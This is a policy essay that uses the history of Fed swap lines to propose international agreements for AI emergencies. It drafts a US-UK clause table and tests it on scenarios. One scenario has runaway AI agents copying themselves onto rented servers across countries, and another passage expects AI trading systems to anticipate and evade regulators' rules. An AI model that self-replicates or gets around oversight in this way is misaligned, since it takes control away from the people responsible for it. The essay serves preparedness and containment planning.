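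An exported chip leaves the country, but Anthropic's models stayed on the machines that ran them and only their answers went abroad. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a model a question and gets a reply. Export specialists told Reuters that the export regulations don't control remote access. Members of Congress wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about what *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) calls "a significant new application of export control authorities".

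The Fed's reading of "cable transfers" was also creative. But by 2008 the Fed had relied on it for more than 45 years, and every central bank that signed an agreement could see how the Fed understood its powers. A government that needs to restrict an AI model in an emergency may not want to argue about its legal authority at the same time.

### What happened to users abroad

Other governments seem to have had no say in the order. Two days after it, the European Commission was still working out the effects on European users (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The British government began lobbying for an exemption that weekend, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The quote comes from one anonymous source, though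 Britain did not get separate treatment. The Commerce Department did not even have other American agencies review the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

The order also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries from the models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of talks, and the EU lost it within days. When the Commerce Department relaxed the order on June 26, it allowed Mythos 5 only for American companies and agencies. On July 1, with the order gone, the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

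If the software attack had begun on June 13, European hospitals would have faced it without either model. The attackers could have continued with any other model they had.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries should "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

The episode supports one part of the fourth premise. The US government stopped two of the world's strongest models within hours, which suggests that it could also stop a closed model that was helping attackers. But the conditions were easy, because the developer was American, had full control of the models and obeyed at once. And the department used its power to withhold something from other countries, while the premise also requires an authority that can decide to share.

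### Licensing without published rules

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. In early July the administration reportedly approved a wider launch. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner asks which models the government's framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. As of October the administration had not published the answers.

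Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that often opposes Trump. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He objects that the process is unpublished and could favour a president's friends. He wants Congress to require disclosure, allow companies to go to court and perhaps reserve the right to overrule the president. He mentions two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

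The question about foreign governments matters most for mutual help. In 2008, a foreign central bank needed only the Fed's approval. A foreign government that wants a restricted American model now needs the developer to agree and Washington not to object. The EU had the developer's agreement in early June and lost access anyway. Access remained uncertain even after the order ended. DW reports that Anthropic had to promise to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, and that the department kept the option of restoring the restrictions.

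Publishing the rules would let other governments find out before an emergency whether they could count on American models, and make other plans if they couldn't. It would not by itself make Washington more generous.

### Companies hold the switches

Central banks could create money without asking a private owner for permission, but in an AI emergency, companies control most of the means of shutting down a model. Which company can act depends on where the model is running.

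| Where the model is running | Who can stop it directly |
|---|---|
| The developer's own machines | The developer |
| A cloud firm's machines, under contract with the developer | The developer or the cloud firm |
| Rented servers, as an escaped or stolen copy | The company that rents out the servers |
| A private computer, as a downloaded copy | The computer's owner |

Some of Anthropic's customers reached its models through other companies' clouds. When the models returned in July, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) listed Anthropic's own services separately from the clouds of Amazon and Google.

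If the runaway agents work by sending requests to the developer's closed model, the developer can stop them by closing their accounts, but it can't if they have taken a copy of the model. Suppose copies are running on 1,000 rented servers, one on each. A large American cloud firm owns 600 of the servers, European firms own 300, and small companies that don't answer messages at night own 100. The American and European firms could shut down their machines within an hour and still leave 100 copies running, each able to rent another server.

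Cloud firms can often act faster than governments because their contracts let them suspend a customer who threatens security. They don't have to work out which country's law applies first. But they have to find the right machines, and a firm that switches off a hospital's server by mistake may face a lawsuit. Some firms have also led customers to expect them to resist government orders. Microsoft has promised Europeans that it would go to court if any government told it to suspend its operations there, according to RUSI. This promise protects Europe from a political cut-off like the one in June. It probably would not stop Microsoft from closing one dangerous account, but a broad American order to shut down European servers could end up in court while the agents kept running.

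The Paris declaration of November 2026, which also contains the weak promises on alerts described earlier, tries to secure the companies' cooperation. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the companies that promised shutdown mechanisms. The promise covers only operations within their control, which is reasonable because nobody can promise to turn off somebody else's computer, but it leaves out the escaped copies. Amazon and Google, which rent out much of the world's computing capacity, are not among the signatories.

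The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility according to who controls the models, access to them, and the systems that use them. Under that division, the most important people for responding to the runaway agents may be the night staff of companies that have never developed a model and that no AI law mentions.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. A government can order the developer and other websites to stop offering the file, but it can't recover copies people have already downloaded, because it doesn't know who has them. The European Commission's power to have a model recalled is of little use here because, unlike a car maker recalling a faulty car, the developer has no list of owners to contact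 and no way to disable their copies.

Even if governments got 99% of the 50,000 people who had downloaded a model to delete it, 500 copies would remain, and anyone who kept one could upload it again. Strong open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so any restriction can keep a dangerous ability away from attackers for only a limited time.

Khawam thinks export controls can still help at certain chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is computing power, because the largest models need many specialised chips, and a cloud firm can refuse to rent them to a suspicious customer or cut that customer off later. This does little against a smaller model that runs on one good desktop computer. The authorities then have to find the person, in a country whose police will cooperate, and seize the machine.

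## What can be settled before the emergency

An authority that is allowed to help may still spend days negotiating the terms. The fifth premise is that states can settle those terms in advance and will keep to them when doing so becomes expensive or unpopular. Central banks have tested this repeatedly since 1962 by opening, dropping and reopening swap lines. European governments relied on written promises to cooperate, which were weaker and failed when the bank Fortis got into trouble in the autumn of 2008.

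### The network that the Fed gave up

The Fed's first network of swap lines began in January 1962, when Charles Coombs of the New York Fed met Julien-Pierre Koszul of the Bank of France in a Paris apartment and they worked out a 90-day swap of $50 million. At the time, the Fed wanted to defend the dollar's exchange rate and stop foreigners from exchanging their dollars for American gold. According to Sahasrabuddhe's *Bankers' Trust*, Coombs had lines with seven European central banks by the end of the year. The network later grew to 14 central banks and the BIS, with $11.7 billion available.

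A small swap line could be enlarged quickly. Coombs wanted to offer Britain up to $300 million, but a Bank of England official who distrusted him negotiated the amount down to $50 million. When investors sold pounds heavily in 1963, the two sides raised the line to $500 million.

The lines fell out of use, and in 1996 the Fed's policy committee discussed ending them. William McDonough, the committee's vice chairman, thought they would need no formal replacement. He went to the BIS meetings in Basel ten times a year, so if a problem arose he would be talking to people he knew very well. The Fed, chaired by Alan Greenspan, dissolved the network and kept only small lines with Canada and Mexico.

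The attacks of September 11, 2001 tested McDonough's view. They damaged the systems New York's banks used to pay each other, and some European banks could not get the dollars they needed. The Fed opened a $50 billion line for the ECB on September 12, raised Canada's line from $2 billion to $10 billion on September 13, and opened a $30 billion line for the Bank of England on September 14. The New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a Yale case study, dates the written agreement with the ECB to September 13, a day after the ECB first drew on the line. The ECB's drawings peaked at $19.5 billion, and it had repaid everything by September 17. Canada and Britain drew nothing, and all three arrangements ended after 30 days.

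The central banks did this while the Fed's chairman, the president of the New York Fed and the Treasury secretary were all abroad. Earlier planning may have helped. A Wall Street Journal headline a week after the attacks credited a "Y2K blueprint", meaning the preparations for computer failures at the start of 2000.

The Fed could open a swap line within a day in 2001, but in 2007 it took about four months from the first strains in dollar lending. The governors knew one another in both cases. The Fed was faster in 2001 because everyone could see what had caused the dollar shortage, nobody blamed the European banks for it, and it was likely to end soon. In 2007 the Fed and the ECB disagreed about whose problem it was. McDonough was right about emergencies with an obvious cause, but the software attack and the runaway agents would probably be more like 2007.

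### Standing members and everyone else

In November 2009 the Fed economist Nathan Sheets proposed keeping permanent swap lines with six central banks. He worried that the officials who had negotiated the lines would be gone by the next crisis, and that their successors would have to negotiate new ones from the beginning. The Fed's policy committee let all the lines expire in February 2010. Three months later, Greece's debts set off a new shortage of dollars in Europe, and the committee had to meet on a Sunday to reopen five of the lines.

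The paperwork was ready this time, and the ECB drew dollars two days later. According to the New Bagehot Project's study of these lines, the four largest were again unlimited and Canada's was again $30 billion. The other nine central banks that had lines in 2008 were not given them this time. Fed officials noticed that Mexico, one of the six on Sheets's list, was missing, and decided to explain this only if asked.

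In October 2013 the Fed and the five central banks turned these into standing lines, which have no expiry date. When the pandemic sent companies and investors around the world rushing for dollars in March 2020, those five banks could draw at once. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020) reports that four of them drew $206 billion in the week to March 25. Nine other central banks had to wait for the Fed to announce new temporary lines on March 19. Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden could each borrow up to $60 billion, and Denmark, Norway and New Zealand up to $30 billion each.

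| Emergency | What existed beforehand | How soon help came | Most outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | Small lines with Canada and Mexico | ECB drew the next day | $19.5 billion |
| 2007–2008 | Small lines with Canada and Mexico | First new lines after about four months | $583 billion |
| May 2010 | Lines that had expired in February | ECB drew two days after they reopened | $109 billion, in 2012 |
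| March 2020 | Five standing lines, nine expired ones | At once for the five; later for the nine | $449 billion |

Even an expired agreement saved time. South Korea's central bank held its first auction of swap-line dollars on March 31, 2020, 12 days after the Fed announced the swap line. In 2008 the same step had taken almost five weeks.

It is harder to show that banks in the five standing countries fared better as a result. The $206 billion shows that they got dollars quickly, but these are also the countries whose banks use the most dollars. Some evidence comes from calmer times, when the cost of borrowing dollars in Denmark, which had no line, rose above the ceiling a line would have set. *The global network of liquidity lines* (Bahaj, Fuchs and Reis, 2026) compared 42 countries over 16 years and found smaller gaps of this kind between currencies whose central banks had closer connections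 through such lines. This is only a correlation, and countries with calm markets may find it easier to get connected. A better test for 2020 would compare similar countries, such as Switzerland and Sweden, during the days when only Switzerland had a line.

A standing line also does not oblige the Fed to lend. The Fed can refuse any draw, and its policy committee renews the lines every year. Under Greenspan, the Fed ended an earlier set of standing lines after more than 30 years. The current lines still save the five central banks a negotiation, because the contract is signed, the price is known and their staff have worked with both.

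States could prepare for an AI emergency in the same way by agreeing on who may request access to a restricted model, how the developer will check their identity, and what they may do with the results. The EU had no such agreement with Washington when it lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### Fortis and the European memoranda

Before 2008, EU governments knew that a bank with branches in several countries might fail and that no single authority would be in charge. They responded with memoranda of understanding, written statements of how they intended to cooperate. In the first, in effect from July 2005, finance ministries, central banks and bank supervisors agreed to share information in a crisis and to prepare plans. In April 2006 they rehearsed a cross-border banking crisis together.

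In a second memorandum, from June 2008, they agreed to look for the solution with the lowest total cost to all the countries involved. If a rescue needed public money, they would share the cost fairly, taking into account how much each country stood to suffer and which country's supervisors had been responsible. But neither memorandum was legally binding, and the second contained no formula for the shares and no fund to pay them from.

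Fortis, a bank and insurer with large businesses in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, faced a loss of confidence less than four months later. It had strained its finances in 2007 to buy part of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. On Sunday, September 28, 2008, the three governments agreed to put in €11.2 billion: €4.7 billion from Belgium, €4 billion from the Netherlands and €2.5 billion from Luxembourg. Even in this joint rescue, each government was buying a stake in the part of the bank in its own country.

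Fortis kept losing money to withdrawals. On October 3 the Dutch government bought Fortis's Dutch businesses outright for €16.8 billion. Belgium took over the rest of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell most of it to BNP Paribas of France. Ireland, whose authorities the memorandum also covered, had guaranteed its banks that week without warning its partners.

Good intentions were not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the countries rescue a bank together, they lose €10 billion in total, of which the Dutch expect to pay €6 billion. If they break it up, they lose €12 billion, but the Dutch lose only €5 billion. The Dutch government saves €1 billion by leaving, while the other countries' loss rises from €4 billion to €7 billion. An agreement to divide the cost fairly cannot prevent this, because the governments disagree about what is fair, and each has to justify its share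 to its own parliament.

The rehearsal could not settle the question either, because in an exercise no minister has to find €4 billion by Monday morning. Officials can still use one to practise phone calls and find out which phone numbers are out of date.

Since 2016 the euro area has had an authority, the Single Resolution Board, that can decide what happens to a large failing bank, and a rescue fund that banks themselves pay into. In June 2017 the board arranged the overnight sale of Spain's Banco Popular to its rival Santander for one euro. That case was easier than Fortis because private investors bore the losses, leaving governments none to divide.

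The Paris declaration on AI resembles the memoranda of 2005 and 2008. Its signatories value early warning and shared information, but have not agreed who will pay or who will accept damage at home to protect another country. If they rehearse an AI emergency, the useful part would be making the unpleasant decisions. For example, a government might have to say whether it would shut down a data centre that runaway agents were using to attack a neighbouring country, even though hospitals at home relied on it.

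### How AI could speed up a panic

In the funding run, even a phone call between two central banks could be too slow, though they have already signed every agreement they need. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) expect that with AI, a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. They also use a simple game to explain why AI would make crises more likely.

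In the game, many traders each decide whether to stay in a market or run, for instance by selling assets or refusing to renew loans. The financial system's strength, θ, is the share of traders who can run before it collapses. Staying costs a trader c, and brings in b if the system survives. Running has a payoff of zero.

No trader knows θ exactly or what the others will do. A trader who is undecided between running and staying treats every possible share of runners as equally likely, so the chance that the share stays below θ is θ. Staying is then worth b × θ − c on average, which is zero when θ equals c/b. If the system is weaker than that, traders run and it collapses.

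AI changes this threshold because it is fast. A human who tries to run gets out in time only with probability p, while an AI system always does. If AI makes the decisions for a share μ of the market, the threshold becomes:

threshold = (c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

With c/b at 0.4 and p at 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 when all traders are human, 0.3 when AI handles half the market, and 0.4 when AI handles all of it. A system with a strength of 0.25 would therefore survive with only human traders but collapse once AI handled half the market, even if its banks were just as healthy.

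Danielsson and Uthemann describe two other effects. AI systems can measure the state of the market more precisely, so fewer run by mistake in good times, but nearly all run together in bad times. Because they also learn from similar data, a public signal, such as a sudden fall in one price, can lead each system to predict that the others will run, which is reason enough for it to run too.

### Facilities that open without a meeting

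Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks commit in advance to lending that starts automatically. Such a commitment can work before anyone borrows. AI systems might, for example, sell an asset at $95 in order to buy it back at $75 after a crash. If central banks have already committed to emergency lending that will stop the fall at $90, the systems can gain at most $5, and selling may no longer be worth the risk. An open swap line limits the cost of borrowing dollars in a similar way.

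A rule for swap lines might let the ECB lend up to $50 billion whenever the foreign exchange basis stays above two percentage points for ten minutes. The two central banks would have agreed on the collateral and the interest rate long before. Such a rule would have saved a few hours on September 12, 2001, and could have saved months of argument in 2007 about whose problem the shortage was.

The case for automatic lending is plausible but untested. The game has no central bank, so the argument that lending would prevent a run does not follow from the model. AI in the game is also a rational agent that pursues its own profit, while real systems may misread a crisis unlike any in their training data. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves think AI will be least reliable when the decisions matter most.

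An automatic rule can also go wrong in ways that a committee might notice. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that a small, coordinated campaign of false information could start a run. Such a campaign could also trigger the emergency lending. They also expect AI systems to anticipate the authorities' rules and find ways around them, so they doubt that the trading halts that have contained high-speed trading will be enough.

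A trader could even stage the emergency for profit. A fund might buy $1 billion of an asset at $91, then spread a rumour that pushes the price to $90. If the central bank's lending then lifts the price to $95, the fund makes about $44 million. A human official might see that nothing else in the market is under stress and wait. The central bank can make the trick harder by requiring several independent signals before it lends, but each extra signal may delay help in a real crisis.

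A false alarm matters more when the authorities can't undo what the rule does. If the Fed lends $50 billion on a false alarm, it gets the money back with interest, but nobody can undo a week's access to a restricted model. Criminals could also exploit automatic shutdowns by faking the signs of a runaway agent on a hospital's server, so that the cloud firm shuts the server down.

False alarms also add up across states. If 30 states each have a trigger that goes off wrongly once in 1,000 days, there will be about 11 false alarms a year. States could tolerate that many unnecessary warnings, but not that many unnecessary releases of a hacking model. Automatic rules therefore suit alerts, cash loans, orders to preserve computer records and perhaps a short freeze on newly rented servers. A person should still decide whether to hand over a model or a secret patch, though officials can agree beforehand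 on who decides and how quickly.

### Can other countries still count on the Fed?

The arrangement that has held up best is now in some doubt. In March 2025 Reuters reported that European officials had informally discussed whether they could still rely on the Fed for dollars. Its six sources thought a refusal highly unlikely, and the Fed had not hinted at one, but the Trump administration's policies had shaken their trust in the US government. In April the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, said publicly that the Fed stood ready to supply dollars through the standing lines.

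Since then, news about swap lines has mostly concerned favours to friendly countries. Bove (2026), in *Dollar swaps were once emergency lifelines for foreign powers*, reports that the US Treasury announced a $20 billion swap arrangement in October 2025 for Argentina, whose president is a Trump ally. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several countries in the Middle East and Asia had asked for swap lines. The United Arab Emirates was among those in talks, and its officials wanted a line with the Fed itself. The country's trade minister called this "an elite matter" and said it was not about a bailout.

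Some Americans welcome the change. An opinion piece in May, The Wall Street Journal's *This Economic Weapon Is Worth Congress’s Attention* (2026), describes swap lines as an inexpensive tool of foreign policy and calls for Congress to loosen the rules on using them. The economist Kenneth Rogoff told Reuters he would not be surprised if the administration used them as a weapon. Economists at the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, warned in June that using them this way could backfire. If governments think emergency dollars come with political conditions, they will hold and borrow fewer dollars, and the United States will lose some of the advantages of issuing the world's main currency.

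The Argentine swap is weak evidence about the Fed's own lines. The Treasury paid for it from a fund of nearly $220 billion that presidents have long used for foreign policy, while the Fed's policy committee controls the Fed's lines.

A dispute in August 2026 involved the Fed more directly. It concerned the FIMA repo facility, which the Fed created in March 2020 for a wider group of central banks. Each can borrow up to $60 billion overnight against US Treasury bonds it keeps in New York. On July 31 the American and Japanese governments bought yen together to support its price. Two days later Bessent wrote publicly that the Fed should raise the limit, and Japan said it planned to use the facility to buy more yen.

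*The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets, 2026) treats raising the limit as an early test for Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chairman in May. Three officials could approve a higher limit: Warsh, the vice chairman and the president of the New York Fed. The full committee could take back the authority to decide, so a majority would at least have to accept the change. The article opposes it because the Fed created the facility to deal with widespread shortages of dollars, whereas Japan wants to influence its exchange rate.

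The Federal Reserve did not refuse to honour any of the five standing lines in these episodes. The more immediate risk is that the Treasury gains a say in who gets dollars and for what purpose. A central bank would then still have its contract, but before each draw it would have to wonder whether its government was on good terms with Washington.

Doubt about the lines harms countries that have already adapted to them. Bahaj and colleagues found that countries reduced their foreign reserves after becoming better connected only because one of their partners had signed a new agreement. If a line fails after that, the country is worse off than if nobody had offered it one. A government takes the same risk if it stops training its own security experts because an ally has promised access to a strong AI model.

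Many countries also depend on central banks other than the Fed. At the end of 2025 there were 177 swap agreements worldwide, and a country without a Fed line may still reach dollars through a chain of them. For example, its central bank may have a line with China's, which has one with the ECB, which has one with the Fed. If each of the three lines has a 95% chance of holding in a crisis, the whole chain has about an 86% chance (0.95³). Bahaj and colleagues calculate that if China had cancelled its lines in December 2025, 12 countries with 24% of the world's output would have lost their connection to dollars.

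### A pool of dollars without the Fed

If the Fed did refuse, the economist Robert McCauley thinks other central banks could partly replace it. In a column that Asia Times republished, he proposes that the 14 central banks that had Fed lines in 2008 and 2020 lend one another the dollars they already own. At the end of 2021 they held about $1.9 trillion in safe American assets, more than three times the peak of the Fed's swap lending in 2008. Their countries account for about three-quarters of the dollar debts of banks based outside the United States.

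Central banks sent emergency funds across borders long before 2008. In December 1857 Austria's central bank sent a train with almost ten million ounces of silver to Hamburg, in time to save most of the city's banks. In 1890 the Bank of France lent the Bank of England £3 million in gold. Several groups of countries already run shared dollar funds, such as the Chiang Mai Initiative in Asia.

McCauley acknowledges that a pool can run out, so it reassures markets less than a lender that creates dollars, as South Korea found in 2008 when it lent from its own reserves. He also notes that the money is invested, mostly in securities that the central banks would first have to turn into cash. They could borrow against their Treasury bonds through the Fed's repo facility, but then they would need the Fed after all. If the Fed closed that facility too, they would have to sell the bonds or borrow against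 them in the market. McCauley expects the resulting disruption to push the Fed to protect the American economy.

Countries that doubt their access to American AI models could set up a similar pool of open-weight models, chips and expert teams. It would also be second best, because its models would be months behind the strongest restricted ones. The chips and experts could run out in a large emergency, as the dollars could, but each member could keep its own copies of the models, and no foreign government could cut off access to a model already downloaded.

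## A possible agreement, tried on three emergencies

Central banks can share dollars quickly because they work from signed contracts. Proposals for joint responses to AI incidents have not become signed contracts, though several of their parts could go into one.

### Three proposals

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, March 2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues expect governments to accept binding international rules on AI only after a crisis. They list what states should have ready when one comes.

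The main proposed tool is a treaty that diplomats draft in advance. States would agree on its scope, duties and wording, divide it into modules to suit different crises, and keep it until they need it. Diplomats did something similar with a treaty amendment on refrigerant gases, which they drafted years before states adopted it in Kigali in 2016.

The treaty would contain "red lines", kinds or levels of risk that the signatories consider unacceptable. Crossing one would trigger a specific procedure, such as a duty to report the threat if somebody uses AI to design a biological weapon. Wilkinson and her co-authors also want national AI safety institutes to have a formal role in emergencies and host rapid-response teams from allied countries.

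The Chatham House paper leaves open where most of the red lines should be. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, and with less than four weeks left they have not done so. The Chatham House paper also recommends leaving "enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty limitations" until states are ready to bring the treaty into force. This would make drafting easier, but the European memoranda of 2008 also left cost-sharing vague, and the joint rescue of Fortis broke down within a week.

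Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* makes a second proposal. When Grok began producing sexualised images of real people, governments reacted within days but separately. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Brazil's chief prosecutor gave the company five days to stop, and French officials raided its offices in Paris. The company then blocked the images only where they were illegal.

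The article calls for a Rapid Response Network of the AI safety institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada, and would include China. Members would have to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border. Governments would also sign agreements to notify one another of incidents and to respond within their "domestic capabilities". The agreements would set a minimum response that every signatory could manage. The article estimates that they could start working within months, because they need no new treaty body.

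It does not define the minimum response, the harms that count or the data to exchange. The lack of a minimum response is the most serious gap. If a government has no legal power to switch off a server, a duty to act within its capabilities may require nothing of it.

The third proposal is the public registry of emergency plans in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Mengesha suggests that an independent panel write the scenarios. Each plan would follow a standard form and state what would trigger a company or agency to act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and overlaps. Good plans could help a company win government contracts or get access to public computing. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met.

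Such a registry might have shown the British and American authorities, months before the Lehman weekend, that each was counting on the other. But Mengesha does not set the size of the bonds or say who would decide that a trigger had been met. Mengesha also considers worldwide coordination unrealistic for now and prefers to start within countries or between pairs of them, leaving the details for later work.

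So none of the three proposals specifies what one state would give another or who would pay for it, which are the terms that a swap contract defines best.

### From a currency contract to an AI agreement

The New York Fed's *U.S. Dollar-Euro Swap Agreement* (2010) is only five pages long, plus signatures. Its statement of purpose is almost identical to the one in the New York Fed's *Dollar-Euro Swap Agreement* (2001). The two sides still have to agree on each swap, but the contract settles nearly everything else, including how much notice the ECB must give, how to set the interest rate and what happens if the ECB repays late.

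The table below adapts this model to an agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom. They are a fairly easy pair, because they are allies and Britain has a skilled AI Security Institute. "Swap line" marks terms drawn from the Fed's contracts or from how the lines worked in 2008, and "proposal" marks terms drawn from published ideas about AI incidents. "Invented" marks terms made up purely for illustration, including all the amounts and time limits for AI help.

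| Clause | Draft terms | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parties | The two national cybersecurity agencies sign. So do the offices that control exports and the developers that will supply models. | Swap line for the agencies; the rest invented |
| 2. Trigger | Each side warns the other at once if a developer loses control of a model, a thief takes a model's weights, AI helps somebody build a weapon of mass destruction, or an AI attack hits critical services. A warning is not an admission of fault. Help follows if both sides agree. | Proposal; last sentence from the swap line |
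| 3. Contacts | Each side answers one phone number at all hours and replies to requests within an hour. A recorded call counts as a formal request. | Swap line for recorded calls; the rest invented |
| 4. Supply | Patches and threat data; 50 accounts on a restricted model for 14 days; ten experts; a 24-hour freeze of named servers. Central banks handle cash through their own lines. | Proposal for expert teams; the rest invented |
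| 5. Distribution | The recipient's agency decides which hospitals and companies get help. | Swap line |
| 6. Losses | The recipient pays for damage caused by help that it passes on. A developer pays to clean up after its own escaped model. | Swap line; second sentence invented |
| 7. Price | Either side may ask for help. The first 14 days are free, and after that the recipient pays the cost. | Swap line for reciprocity; price invented |
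| 8. Secrets | The recipient does not train models on the answers it gets, and reports any flaw it finds to the program's maker. It keeps an unpublished patch secret for up to 72 hours. | Proposal in outline; details invented |
| 9. Duration | The agreement has no end date, and either side can leave with six months' notice. Help already under way continues. Each side tells the other if it can no longer do its part. | Swap line |
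| 10. Exercises | The parties hold two a year, one of them at night and without notice. | Proposal; details invented |
| 11. Publication | The parties publish the agreement without the contact details, and report each use within 90 days. | Swap line; 90 days invented |

The New York Fed signed the 2010 contract at the direction of the Fed's policy committee, which had the power to approve it. A cybersecurity agency has no such power over a frontier model. Unless the US Commerce Department also signs the agreement, the department could cut off British users the next day, as it did in June 2026.

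The draft makes warnings compulsory and help voluntary. The first three triggers are the ones that Gomez and Machado want to apply before anyone has confirmed harm. The rule that a warning admits no fault comes from the EU's code of practice, and Zhang and colleagues think it encourages companies to share information quickly. "Loses control" still needs a definition. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, companies' published safety frameworks contain no clear threshold for when a loss of control should start an emergency response.

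The Fed and the ECB exchange contact details separately from their swap contract, so they can update the details without renegotiating the contract. Under the New York Fed's *U.S. Dollar-Euro Swap Agreement* (2014), a recorded phone call is enough to give notice. The same rule would be useful during an AI incident at night, and the recording would show who asked for what.

**Distribution and losses.** In 2008 the ECB chose which banks got dollars and bore the loss if one failed. Under the draft agreement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would choose which hospitals got a patch, and Britain would pay if the patch broke a hospital's scanners. The developer would still have to monitor how British engineers used its model to catch misuse, so it would see more of the final users' activity than the Fed did.

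If the ECB repays late, the contract turns the unpaid amount into a new overnight swap, and the Fed can ultimately use the euros it holds to cover what it is owed. Clause 8 has no such protection, so the only penalty for misusing a model's answers would be losing early access to new models.

**Reciprocity.** It can be worth putting promises of help in both directions into an agreement, even when nearly all the help goes one way. In April 2009 the Fed arranged to borrow foreign currencies as well as lend dollars. It could draw up to £30 billion, €80 billion, ¥10 trillion and 40 billion Swiss francs. The Federal Reserve's *Central bank liquidity swaps*, last updated that month, reports that the Fed had not drawn any of this money. In an AI agreement, Britain could offer its model testers, its investigators and its power to freeze servers on its territory.

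**Secrets.** Mengesha recommends giving different users different levels of access and delaying the release of sensitive information, but doesn't propose specific rules. The 72 hours in the draft are a compromise between protecting hospitals first and limiting how long everyone else is exposed.

The 2010 contract had an end date, and either side could leave with 30 days' notice. The 2014 version has no end date and requires six months' notice. Under both, a party must tell the other if a change in law or circumstances prevents it from doing its part. In June 2026 such a duty would have required Washington to tell London about its order against Anthropic's models, but Britain would still have lost access.

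**Exercises and publication.** The swap contracts have no clause on exercises. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend exercises for AI, as does Mengesha. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the World Internet Conference's comparison of 24 countries, checks whether each has joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. Participation is easy to count but shows little about whether anyone made a hard decision. The Federal Reserve set a good precedent for publication when it put its 2011 swap contracts online and blacked out only signatures, contacts and personal details.

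### The software attack

Suppose the attackers strike early on a Saturday, using a flaw in a program whose maker is American.

| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | At 1 a.m. in London, the attackers break into two British hospitals |
| 3 | The National Cyber Security Centre finds that they used an unknown flaw |
| 4 | It calls its American counterpart and asks for help |
| 5 | British engineers log in to a restricted American model |
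| 6 | American experts join them by video |
| 10 | The engineers find the flaw, and the program's maker tells customers which feature to switch off for now |
| 12 | The attackers reach American hospitals, so Washington keeps its ten experts at home |
| 20 | The maker finishes a patch, and critical services in both countries get it first |
| 30 | All other customers get the patch |

The agreement works quite well here. The British engineers already have accounts, nobody argues about the price, and the American experts can keep advising by video after their trip is cancelled. The early hours matter a great deal because if break-ins doubled every two hours, there would be 64 by hour 10 and about 8,200 by hour 24. Under Just Security's proposal, the safety institutes could wait until hour 24, or even 48, before exchanging any data.

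The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows what would probably go wrong under the draft agreement, which has no clause requiring organisations such as hospitals to install a fix. WannaCry was a program that locked computers for ransom and spread around the world through a flaw in Microsoft's software. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran, which protected computers in many countries within hours.

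The agreement also covers only two countries. If 30 countries used the program, covering every pair would take 435 agreements (30 × 29 ÷ 2). A shared technical body would work better, because each country would join once and send a single report. National computer emergency teams already belong to such groups, including a worldwide one called FIRST.

A hotline would help if the criminals seemed to be in Russia or China, because the government there could deny involvement, or even arrest them, before anyone retaliated. A new treaty would add little in the first two days.

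### The runaway agents

At hour 0, a developer in California discovers that some of its AI agents have copied themselves onto rented servers. It calls the American agency at hour 1, and the agency warns the British government at hour 2, although nobody has been harmed yet. The warning lists the accounts the agents used and describes their network traffic. By hour 6, cloud firms have found 250 copies in the United States and 50 in Britain. Another 100 are in five countries that have no agreement with either government.

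Most of what the draft offers is useless at this point, because Britain doesn't need a patch, a powerful model or ten experts. Both countries need the server owners to act at the same time, because agents that lose some of their copies may rent new servers under other names. The freeze in clause 4 does help, but it isn't a loan, and a freeze in Britain helps much less if other countries do nothing.

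Suppose the cloud firms freeze all 300 British and American copies at hour 8. If the remaining 100 copies double every six hours, there are 200 at hour 14 and 400 at hour 20, as many as before the freeze, so the agreement has set the agents back 12 hours. If all seven countries had acted together and missed only four copies, the agents would have needed about 40 hours to get back to 400. That still wouldn't end the emergency, but it would give investigators more time and far fewer copies to look for.

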